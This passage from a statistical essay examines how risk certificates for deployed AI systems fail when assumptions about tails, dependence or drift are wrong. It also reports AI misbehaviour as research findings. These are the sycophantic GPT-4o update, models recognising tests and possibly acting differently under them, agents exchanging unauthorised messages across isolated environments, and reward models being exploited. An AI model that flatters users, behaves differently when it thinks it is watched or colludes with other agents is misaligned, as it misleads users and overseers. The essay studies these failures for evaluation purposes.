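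At that point, the process behaves as if its proxy were 3.31 squared dollars, so the relevant ratio is 3.31/4 ≈ 0.83. If every version behaved like this one, the failure probability would be at most about 1 in 100,000. The exponent greatly strengthens the guarantee when q is slightly below 1, just as it destroys the guarantee when q is slightly above 1.

A small increase in the certificate can therefore cover a modest error of known size. If someone can vouch that the true proxy is at most 10% above 4 squared dollars, the company puts 4.4 into the bound, the certificate rises from $0.60 to $0.61, and the 95% confidence level holds again. If the proxy could be wrong by a factor of 4, the best margin doubles from $0.20 to $0.40. The company cannot cover an error without a known limit. The wholesale accident raises the proxy by a factor of about 100 million.

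A different kind of bound is less sensitive. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, some PAC-Bayes bounds that assume only a limit on the variance depend on 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). In the simplest such bound, which combines Chebyshev's inequality with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin is

√(variance × (chi-square divergence + 1)/(nδ)).

If the true variance is q times the one assumed in a variance-based bound, the failure probability is at most qδ. A true variance 10% above the assumed one therefore raises this limit from 0.05 to 0.055, whatever the posterior. However, the margin is wider than the sub-Gaussian bound's, at $0.09 instead of $0.05 for one fixed version with a variance of 4 squared dollars. For a posterior that puts all its weight on one of e^47 versions that the prior weights equally, the margin is about $1.4 billion.

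### A gap of 0.05 mistaken for 0.1

Karagulyan and Alquier used these two numbers to warn that a certificate with an assumed gap can be wrong. How wrong it is can be worked out from their theorem for a finite set of predictors. For M predictors and an error rate as the loss, the margin is

√(8(1 + ε) × ln(M/δ) × (1 + 1/(nγ))/(nγ)),

provided that n exceeds 50(1 + ε) ln(M/δ)/(ε²γ(1 + 1/(nγ))). Here ε is a positive number that the user chooses.

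Take 20 predictors, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000. With ε = 0.2 and the assumed gap of 0.1, the condition requires about 90,000 observations, so it seems to hold. With the true gap of 0.05, it requires about 180,000, so it fails. The user has checked the condition with the same wrong number that went into the bound. (In the appendix, Karagulyan and Alquier print the condition with an additional factor γ in the numerator, which would cancel the gap. Working through their restriction on λ gives the version in the theorem, without that factor.)

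With ε = 0.3, the condition requires about 43,000 observations for the assumed gap and 87,000 for the true one, and it holds for both. The margin is 0.079 with the assumed gap and 0.112 with the true one, so a gap wrong by a factor of 2 changes the margin by a factor of √2.

The wrong constant affects the confidence more. With the true gap and the best choice of λ, the exponential inequality behind the theorem shows that the margin of 0.079 fails with probability at most 0.76, so the user who reported 95% confidence can defend only 24%. If the gap had been 0.1 as assumed, the same calculation would have given a failure probability of at most 0.029, because the theorem's margin is slightly wider than necessary. The certificate therefore keeps its 95% confidence for any gap down to about 0.0915. Below about 0.046, the inequality gives no guarantee.

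Twenty predictors correspond to a KL of only ln 20 ≈ 3 nats, so the guarantee still holds, in weakened form, when the actual gap is half the assumed one. For a posterior with a KL of 100, an error of a few percent in the gap would be enough to eliminate the guarantee.

Karagulyan and Alquier also consider assuming only that the gap is at least 1/n^a for some a below 1, to guard against overestimating it. They reject this because substituting n^a for 1/γ multiplies the KL term by n^a, which changes the order of magnitude of the bound. The assumption can also still be false. For n = 100,000 and a = 1/4, it requires a gap of at least 0.056, which is above the true gap of 0.05.

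Their alternative bound for φ-mixing data behaves like the sub-Gaussian one, because the dependence enters it where a variance proxy would. For a loss of at most c, the proxy is at most c²(1 + 2S)²/4, where S is the sum of the φ coefficients. For the order database, S ≈ 15.2. If the company's posterior has a KL of 47, the guarantee disappears when the true proxy is 6% above the assumed one, which happens if S is really 15.7.

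### Blocks of 100 conversations

β-mixing bounds usually fail in a different way. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary $\varphi$-mixing and $\beta$-mixing Processes*, note that their φ-mixing bounds are purely exponential, while their β-mixing bound contains an additive term with the mixing coefficient in it. An additive term does not grow with the KL, but it can be large from the start.

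The term comes from blocking, a technique that goes back to Bernstein in 1927 and that Yu developed in 1994. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) uses blocking to prove a PAC-Bayes bound for error rates. Here is the argument for a log of 100,000 conversations.

1. Cut the log into 1,000 blocks of 100 conversations, and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Each group has μ = 500 blocks, and 100 conversations lie between one block and the next block of the same group.

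2. Imagine 500 blocks that have the same distribution inside each block but are independent of one another. Yu's lemma limits how much this changes the probability of any event, to (μ − 1) × β(100) = 499 × β(100).

3. In the imaginary log, the first conversations of the 500 blocks are independent. So are the 500 second conversations, and so on. The proof averages over these 100 sets, so conversations within a block may depend on one another in any way.

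4. Do the same for the other group and add the failure probabilities.

Let p be the empirical error rate and q′ the true one, both averaged over the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ln(p/q′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q′)) ≤ (KL + ln(2(μ + 1)/(δ − 2(μ − 1)β(100))))/μ.

The formula uses a sample size of 500, although the log has 100,000 conversations. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) describes the number of blocks as the effective number of data points in a similar bound.

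The bound multiplies the mixing coefficient β(100) by 2 × 499 = 998, so for δ = 0.05 it exists only if β(100) is below 0.05/998 ≈ 0.00005. Within that range, the assumed value of β(100) hardly changes the certificate. For one fixed version with an empirical error rate of 1%, the certificate is 4.4% if β(100) is zero and 4.5% if it is 0.00002. But if a user assumes 0.00002 and the true value is 0.00005, the failure probability can be as high as 0.08, and if the true value is 0.001, the proof gives no guarantee.

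Counting events in the log cannot show whether β(100) is this small. With 1,000 blocks, the share of blocks in which an event occurs changes in steps of 0.001, which is 20 times the largest permitted β(100). Even if the blocks were independent, an event that occurred in none of them could have a probability of 0.003.

Bounds that estimate more from the data require an even smaller β. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* measures the complexity of a class of models by how well it can fit random noise. If the complexity is an expectation under the true process, the bound adds 2(μ − 1)β(a) to the failure probability, where a is the block length. Estimating the complexity from the log requires blocking again, which doubles the penalty to 4(μ − 1)β(a). With 500 pairs of blocks, β(100) would then have to be below 0.000025. The same factor of 4 appears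 in a concentration inequality in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), which applies blocking to conformal prediction, a method for putting error bars on forecasts.

### Getting β from a known structure

Mohri and Rostamizadeh note in the 2008 paper that one can check mixing and estimate its parameters in some cases, such as Gaussian and Markov processes. The order database is such a case. Its β(k) is 0.32 × 0.95^k, so the company can use the two switching probabilities to calculate the coefficient at any distance without seeing rare events.

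With blocks of 100, β(100) is 0.0019 and the added failure probability is 1.9, which exceeds 1 and makes the bound useless. With blocks of 200, there are 250 pairs and β(200) is about 0.00001, which adds only 0.006. A log of 100,000 conversations contains about 800 faults and 800 recoveries, enough to estimate the second eigenvalue as 0.95 with an error of about 0.003. If the eigenvalue is 0.953, the added failure probability with blocks of 200 is about 0.01.

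Suppose instead that someone guessed 0.95 and the truth was 0.97, with the database still broken 20% of the time. An average outage would then last about 42 conversations, rather than the 25 implied by the guess. With blocks of 200, the added failure probability would be 0.36, so there would be no bound at δ = 0.05. In the Markov-chain bound, correcting the same mistake lowers the gap from 0.0975 to 0.059 and widens the margin by a factor of about 1.3.

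Lengthening the blocks to 400 keeps the added failure probability below 0.001 even if the eigenvalue is 0.97. But it raises the certificate for a fixed version with an empirical error rate of 1% from 6.4% to 9.7%, because only 125 pairs of blocks remain.

People who don't know the structure often assume a rate of decay, such as β(k) ≤ 1/k^r, and choose the block length to suit it. In the Rademacher paper, Mohri and Rostamizadeh recommend a number of blocks that depends on r. For r = 8 and 100,000 observations, the blocks are between 5 and 6 observations long and the added failure probability is 0.036, so a bound at δ = 0.05 exists. If r is really 7, the added probability is 0.2 and there is no bound at δ = 0.05, yet an error of one in the exponent would be hard to notice in any plot of the data.

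This, too, is an upper limit on the failure probability, and it can be far too high because blocking counts all dependence, whether or not it affects the loss much. Suppose the stale copy of the database from the earlier example serves one conversation in 2,000 in the long run, but in stretches that average 10,000 conversations. Then β(100) is about 0.00099 and the added failure probability is 0.99. About 99.5% of logs of 100,000 conversations include none served by the stale copy. But the long-run error rate is only 1.02%, and a certificate of 4.4% remains true on practically every log.

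### Reporting the error that a certificate survives

These calculations need only the certificate's own inputs, so whoever publishes a certificate could publish them too. A sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under other assumptions, would state how wrong the constant can be before the guarantee weakens or vanishes. The following table does this for certificates with a stated failure probability of 0.05.

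| Certificate | Constant as assumed | Failure limit rises to 0.10 | No guarantee left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, KL = 0 | proxy of 4 | 4.9 | 8 |
| Sub-Gaussian, KL = 47 | proxy of 4 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| Sub-Gaussian, KL = 100 | proxy of 4 | 4.03 | 4.12 |
| Markov chain, 20 predictors, n = 100,000 | gap of 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.046 |
| Blocking, 500 pairs, any KL | β(100) of 0.00002 | 0.00007 | 0.00097 |

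The sub-Gaussian rows use the certificate's own λ. A better λ in the analysis improves the first row to 5.2, and that row then never loses its guarantee entirely. The next two rows barely change.

For a posterior with a large KL, such a report would look alarming, and somewhat unfairly, since the risk may exceed the certificate by only half a cent. A more useful report fixes the confidence and shows how the certificate depends on the constant. With λ = 500, the company could write that, with 95% confidence,

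risk ≤ $0.50 + 0.025 × σ²,

where σ² is the true proxy in squared dollars. Nobody has to vouch for a value of σ to publish this line, only for independence and for a finite σ. Readers can put in the value they believe. If the company will release the assistant only when the risk is below $0.75, the certificate supports the release for any σ up to about $3.16. At the $3.80 that the log itself suggests, it gives $0.86. Likewise, the Markov certificate for 20 predictors has a margin of 0.025/√γ for any gap above about 0.043, the smallest gap that meets the condition on n.

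Published simulations partly show how a wrong constant changes a certificate. Karagulyan and Alquier plot how the bound grows as the gap shrinks, and conclude that mild assumptions relating the gap to the log length are unavoidable in practice. But their curves use the true or the estimated gap, so they do not show how often a certificate with a wrong gap fails. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud's simulations come closer, because they include a case in which the assumed effective mass was too high.

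The two kinds of report address different doubts. A reader who thinks σ might be $2.50, not the $2 the company assumed, can calculate the effect from the formula. If the reader thinks a $100,000 accident is possible, substituting its variance proxy of 434 million squared dollars gives a certificate of about $10.9 million per conversation.

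## Measured tails and dependence in AI systems

Measurements can partly show whether light tails or independent errors are plausible for an AI system, and researchers have started to measure both. Most of this work covers quantities that a computer can produce by the thousand, such as reward scores, toxicity ratings and benchmark scores. These measurements bear on the company's dollar losses only by analogy.

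### Reward models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they use a reward model in place of human judges to score its answers. The scores always contain some error, so developers usually penalise the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, hoping to limit how much the trained model can exploit the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty works only if the error has a light tail.

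The change of measure in step 3 of the PAC-Bayes proof explains why. If the error is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² under the starting model, then a trained model at a KL divergence of K has an average error at most σ√(2K) higher. With σ = 1 and K = 0.006, that is 0.11. A heavy tail allows a much larger increase. For an invented example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. A trained model that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 1,000 has a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats, but its average error is about 2 higher. Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds about 2, at an even smaller KL divergence.

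Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The researchers then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which settles at a constant if the tail is a power law.

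Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator alone can't determine whether a tail is heavy, because it also fails to converge for a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Comparison with an exponential distribution is more informative here, and it indicated a light tail for Starling's scores for Llama's texts.

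A sample of 16,000 texts says little about texts that Llama writes less than about once in 5,000 attempts. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences with high rewards, using a method that other researchers had developed to break safety training. The best one scored 2.24, against a typical score of 0.33, but Llama would write it with a probability of about e^−1340. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise its average reward by only about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.026, apparently because of a sign slip.)

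The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out a heavy tail elsewhere. They also measured the reward, which is the sum of the true quality and the error, so its light tail suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Their finding still seems to hold for common open models. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that such models often look light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were built for, and its experiments had to construct heavy-tailed rewards artificially.

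### The same toxicity scores on two scales

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a measured tail can mislead. Zhou had four open language models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, complete 30,000 prompts each. A classifier called Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold. Its shape parameter, the tail index ξ, is positive for a power-law tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. The second moment is finite if ξ is below 1/2.

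In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. Both fits passed a goodness-of-fit test, but each used only the 100 highest scores. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the effect almost vanished. The pilot's 95% interval for the model without noise ran from 0.24 to 1.00, which is too wide to show whether an unbounded loss would have a finite second moment. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices near zero takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold, or about 31,400 prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 125,600 prompts.

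The full run gave values of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models, which would mean very heavy tails. But after Zhou replaced each score s with its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and used a higher threshold, ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0, which means light tails.

Zhou concludes that the tails are light and that the ceiling at 1 made them look heavy. This explanation seems incomplete, because Zhou's own analysis shows that a pile-up at the ceiling pushes ξ towards −1. A simpler explanation is that most scores are tiny, with an average of about 0.003 in the pilot, and the log-odds of a tiny score is nearly its logarithm. A variable whose logarithm has an exponential tail has a power-law tail. The scores may therefore have a heavy tail on their original scale and a light tail on the log-odds scale, until they get close to 1.

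A certificate requires knowing the tail of the loss in the units the company uses to measure it. If a score has a normal distribution and the cost in dollars grows exponentially with the score, the cost is log-normal and so heavy-tailed. A light-tailed score is therefore little evidence about the tail of the cost unless we know how the cost depends on the score.

### Forecasting answers too rare to appear in a test

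In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to predict whether a model would give a dangerous answer to any of a much larger number of queries. They base the forecast on each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even if every answer in the test was harmless.

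The forecast takes three steps.

1. Convert each probability to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does.

2. Assume that the largest scores behave as they would under a Gumbel distribution, one of the three limiting shapes that extreme value theory allows for the maximum of many independent draws. In its tail, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is a straight line in ψ.

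3. Fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the larger number of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above e^−20 (about 2 in a billion) and one in 1,000 has a probability above e^−10 (about 5 in 100,000). The exponent halves when queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about e^−2.5, or 8%, even though the test would almost certainly have shown no dangerous answer.

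Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. For four of Anthropic's models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time.

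The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of 10 were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

This method assumes the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy to the scaling laws of language-model training and with the fit they observed, and they leave tests of other shapes to later work. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. When they used 1,000 test queries to forecast how many queries would exceed a high elicitation probability, the average error was a factor of about 6 with the Gumbel tail and about 11,000 with the normal distribution. More test data made the normal forecast worse.

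Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a jump of six orders of magnitude. They think the method could extrapolate that far, but ten of the highest values in a test can't reveal a kind of query that occurs once in a million and behaves unlike the rest. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so the results don't cover users who change what they ask.

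Harmful answers are rare, so estimating their probability by ordinary sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often therefore gets a weight of one hundredth. With 500 answers, this method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 95% of ordinary samples of that size would contain no harmful answer.

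Before using this method, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 ordinary answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when they took only the single most likely answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 17.9% and 0.3%. Rewording a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer, in one case from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

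Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst case among unseen queries and report that the forecasts were accurate. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to the test and the rest to the simulated deployment. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a given request went to the deployment is 0.7^25, about 1 in 7,500, so the deployment contained new wordings but practically no new requests. The experiment supports forecasts about rewording but provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of requests.

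Importance sampling works because the operator can compute the probability of any answer under its own model, but nobody can compute the probability that customers will ask a given question. The estimates also rely on a language model to classify answers as harmful, and a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces would still be rare in the sample.

### Questions that share a source

An evaluator who treats benchmark questions as independent often makes a mistake that the data can expose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a correction from the social sciences. Call questions that share a source, such as one passage of text, a cluster. The usual squared standard error of the average score is the variance of the scores divided by n. The clustered version adds

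(1/n²) × (sum over pairs of questions in the same cluster of (sᵢ − average)(sⱼ − average)),

where each pair counts twice, once in each order. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

Miller computed both clustered and usual standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with 1,045 passages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of this ratio gives an effective sample size of about 1,030 for DROP.

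The correction still assumes that the clusters are independent, and it has no finite-sample guarantee because it relies on the central limit theorem. An evaluator who wants such a guarantee could instead treat each passage as one observation. For a score between 0 and 1 and one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.051 with 588 passages of equal size, compared with 0.012 if all 9,622 questions were independent. The larger margin holds however strongly the questions about one passage depend on one another.

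Other evaluations show much stronger and much weaker dependence. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, draws about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation between answers under the same rule averages 0.896 across 30 models. The design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation, or about 40, so roughly 5,000 questions are worth about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points and makes three leading models statistically indistinguishable.

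*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured dependence in the score differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subject categories. Across nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks, the median design effect was 1.88, but two pairs had design effects of 31.5 and 6.7. Dependence on the same benchmark can thus vary greatly between model pairs, so a correction borrowed from a different pair may be badly wrong. The estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 clusters.

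Dependence can also be concentrated in the tail. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) scored 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs with a question-answering model. The correlation between scores in the same paragraph was only −0.0026, but the correlation between the events "the score is in the top 10%" was 0.064. Random shuffling would rarely produce a value above 0.0074. An operator who checked only the correlation between scores would have missed this dependence, which matters because a score crossing a threshold often triggers an alarm or a refusal.

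Safety tests have the same problem because testers often generate many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published disclosure in which 4 of 328 prompts revealed a failure. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. With a hypothetical design effect of 4, the evidence would be equivalent to about 1 failure in 82 independent prompts, and the interval would be 0.03% to 6.6%. The paper calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic.

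All these corrections account only for dependence within groups that the analyst chooses. If the company groups its log by hour but every conversation uses the same copy of the database, the clustered and usual standard errors will agree, and neither will show that the copy is stale.

### How slowly dependence fades in text

Text has no obvious groups, so researchers measure how dependence falls with distance. They usually measure mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one character reduces the uncertainty about another. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) argues that mutual information falls as a power of the distance, much more slowly than exponentially. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduces this result on Wikipedia and accepts that long-range correlation exists, but doubts that the method measures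 the decay properly.

Newer measurements also show a long tail of dependence. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025), a power law fitted the mutual information between parts of speech better than an exponential did. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds strong correlations that fade within 5 to 10 characters and weak ones that extend to thousands of characters. In Wikipedia, the weak correlations are smaller and seem to drop more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters.

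The shape of the decay matters for a mixing bound because β(k) is at least as large as the dependence between two single characters k apart. If mutual information falls as a power of the distance, β can't fall exponentially. In an invented example with ten billion characters and the blocking bound at δ = 0.05, blocks of 300 characters are long enough if β halves every 10 characters, which leaves more than 16 million pairs of blocks. If β(k) is 1/k instead, the bound allows fewer than about 11,000 pairs.

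*Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) cites a theorem that no Markov chain with a transition matrix can produce power-law decay. A true power law in English text would therefore rule out modeling it with a finite list of states, and so rule out the method of counting transitions. But autocorrelations that follow a power law for a few thousand characters may still decay exponentially at longer distances. In the output of a language model with a fixed context window, they must eventually do so, perhaps at distances that nobody has measured. Lotfi and colleagues' token-level bounds need no mixing coefficient, so this question does not affect them.

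### Models that make the same mistakes

Operators also assume independence when they use several language models to check one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to classify the logical relation between the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs that 100 people had labelled, and counted a disagreement with the human majority as an error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The design-effect formula gives 2.18 as the equivalent number of independent models (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

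All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would be right about 94% of the time. Two other datasets and a task about preferences gave between 2.0 and 2.5 effective judges. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number above 2.6. Kohli chose sentences on which people often disagree, so the correlation may be lower on questions with clear answers.

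Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks. In one of them, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Some agreement arises because one wrong option is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question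 coincide.

Shared errors do not weaken a PAC-Bayes certificate that covers many similar versions of a model. But if a panel of models decides which answers count as wrong, the certificate bounds the rate at which the panel rejects answers. When the judges share errors, adding more of them barely brings that rate closer to the true error rate.

Separate runs of one system can also interact directly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in separate isolated environments exchanged messages without authorisation. Greenblatt's summary gives the number of agents as about 1,200. Because the agents communicated, their runs could not correctly be counted as 1,200 independent trials.

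### How much a clean sample should change a reader's mind

The benchmark studies show that ordinary samples can refute independence. A sample that shows no violation does not confirm a bound, but it can make an assumption more plausible. How much more depends on how often a violation would have appeared if the assumption were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the process can produce the $100,000 accident. About 90% of logs of 10,000 conversations would miss the accident even if it were possible, so by Bayes' rule a log without one lowers the 20% only to about 18%. If the feared event were a $100 loss that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a log without one would lower the 20% to about 1 in 90,000. To lower the probability that the $100,000 accident is possible from 20% to 1%, the company would need about 320,000 conversations without that accident.

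The same calculation applies to the two copies of the database, where a switch is just as rare. The calculation assumes that test conditions match deployment conditions, but some models behave differently when tested.

Measurements on comparable systems can change the reader's starting figure of 20%. The light tails of open reward models are a reason to expect a light tail in the next reward model of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to expect one in the cost of wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues warn that many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed and give the profit of a stock-trading agent as an example. The company's refunds and mistaken orders are also sums of money, so they probably resemble trading profits more than reward scores.

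## Drift and feedback after release

A variance proxy describes one distribution of losses, and a pseudo-spectral gap describes a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities. After release, the process may not stay fixed. The world can change, the model can change the data it later receives, and the model may behave differently in a test than it does with customers. A certificate that was correct for the old process can then be false for the new one, even if the company knew every constant exactly.

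### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

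These counts prove that the inputs changed, but not that the software made more mistakes. Some of the remaining patients were probably sicker, so a higher alert rate may have been right for them. Still, nobody could assume that an error rate measured the year before applied to these patients. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review of a different kind of software, mentions that a widely used sepsis alert had to be deactivated during the pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

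Drift can also be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients in the later period, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in the training period, which adds 0.08 to its error rate. A test on 10,000 patients in 2010 would have had a margin of 0.012, less than a sixth of that increase.

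It is hard to predict which changes will shift the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* looked for shifts in hospital data around known events. The data did not shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart-damage test in 2015. At another hospital, a change in the frequency of two other blood tests shifted the data.

### A model update trained on user ratings

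OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

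The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model agree more.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery and released the update anyway. A certificate for the thumbs-down rate could have been valid and would still have supported releasing the update. The failure came partly from choosing the wrong loss, which no bound can correct.

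OpenAI also writes that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It attributes this to AI and society changing together. If so, the model's success helped bring in conversations that the older tests hardly covered.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model recognises it as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2025 finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identify their exact purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of two later Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the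 time. The rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

Suppose that the company's assistant recognises a share r of the test conversations and makes no mistakes on those, but behaves on the rest as it does with customers. If the recognised conversations are no easier than the others, then

error rate in use = error rate in the test / (1 − r).

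A certificate of 0.022 for the test becomes 0.040 in deployment if r = 0.455, and 0.0225 if r = 0.023. Both values of r were measured on the same model, so the correction depends on which measurement the company believes. Both may be wrong, since a model can recognise a test and still answer as usual.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and others in which the effect on answers was small at most. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore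 contain information that helps distinguish tests from deployment, but the model may not act on it. Donnelly and colleagues tried several ways to detect from activations whether a model recognised a test in a single conversation, and none was reliable.

The company can avoid the problem by scoring a random sample of real conversations from its archive, because the assistant answered those in ordinary use. But these conversations exist only after release, so they can't help with the decision to release.

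### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) model feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the bank deploys a model with parameters θ, and the performative risk of θ is the model's expected loss on D(θ).

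A PAC-Bayes certificate bounds something else. The log came from an earlier model φ, so the certificate concerns the loss of θ on D(φ). A later overview, *Performative Prediction* (2023), splits the performative risk accordingly:

performative risk of θ = risk of θ on D(φ) + (risk of θ on D(θ) − risk of θ on D(φ)).

Ordinary learning reduces the first term. The overview calls reducing the second term steering, in which a company pushes its users towards behaviour that lowers its losses. A certificate for the first term does not bound the second.

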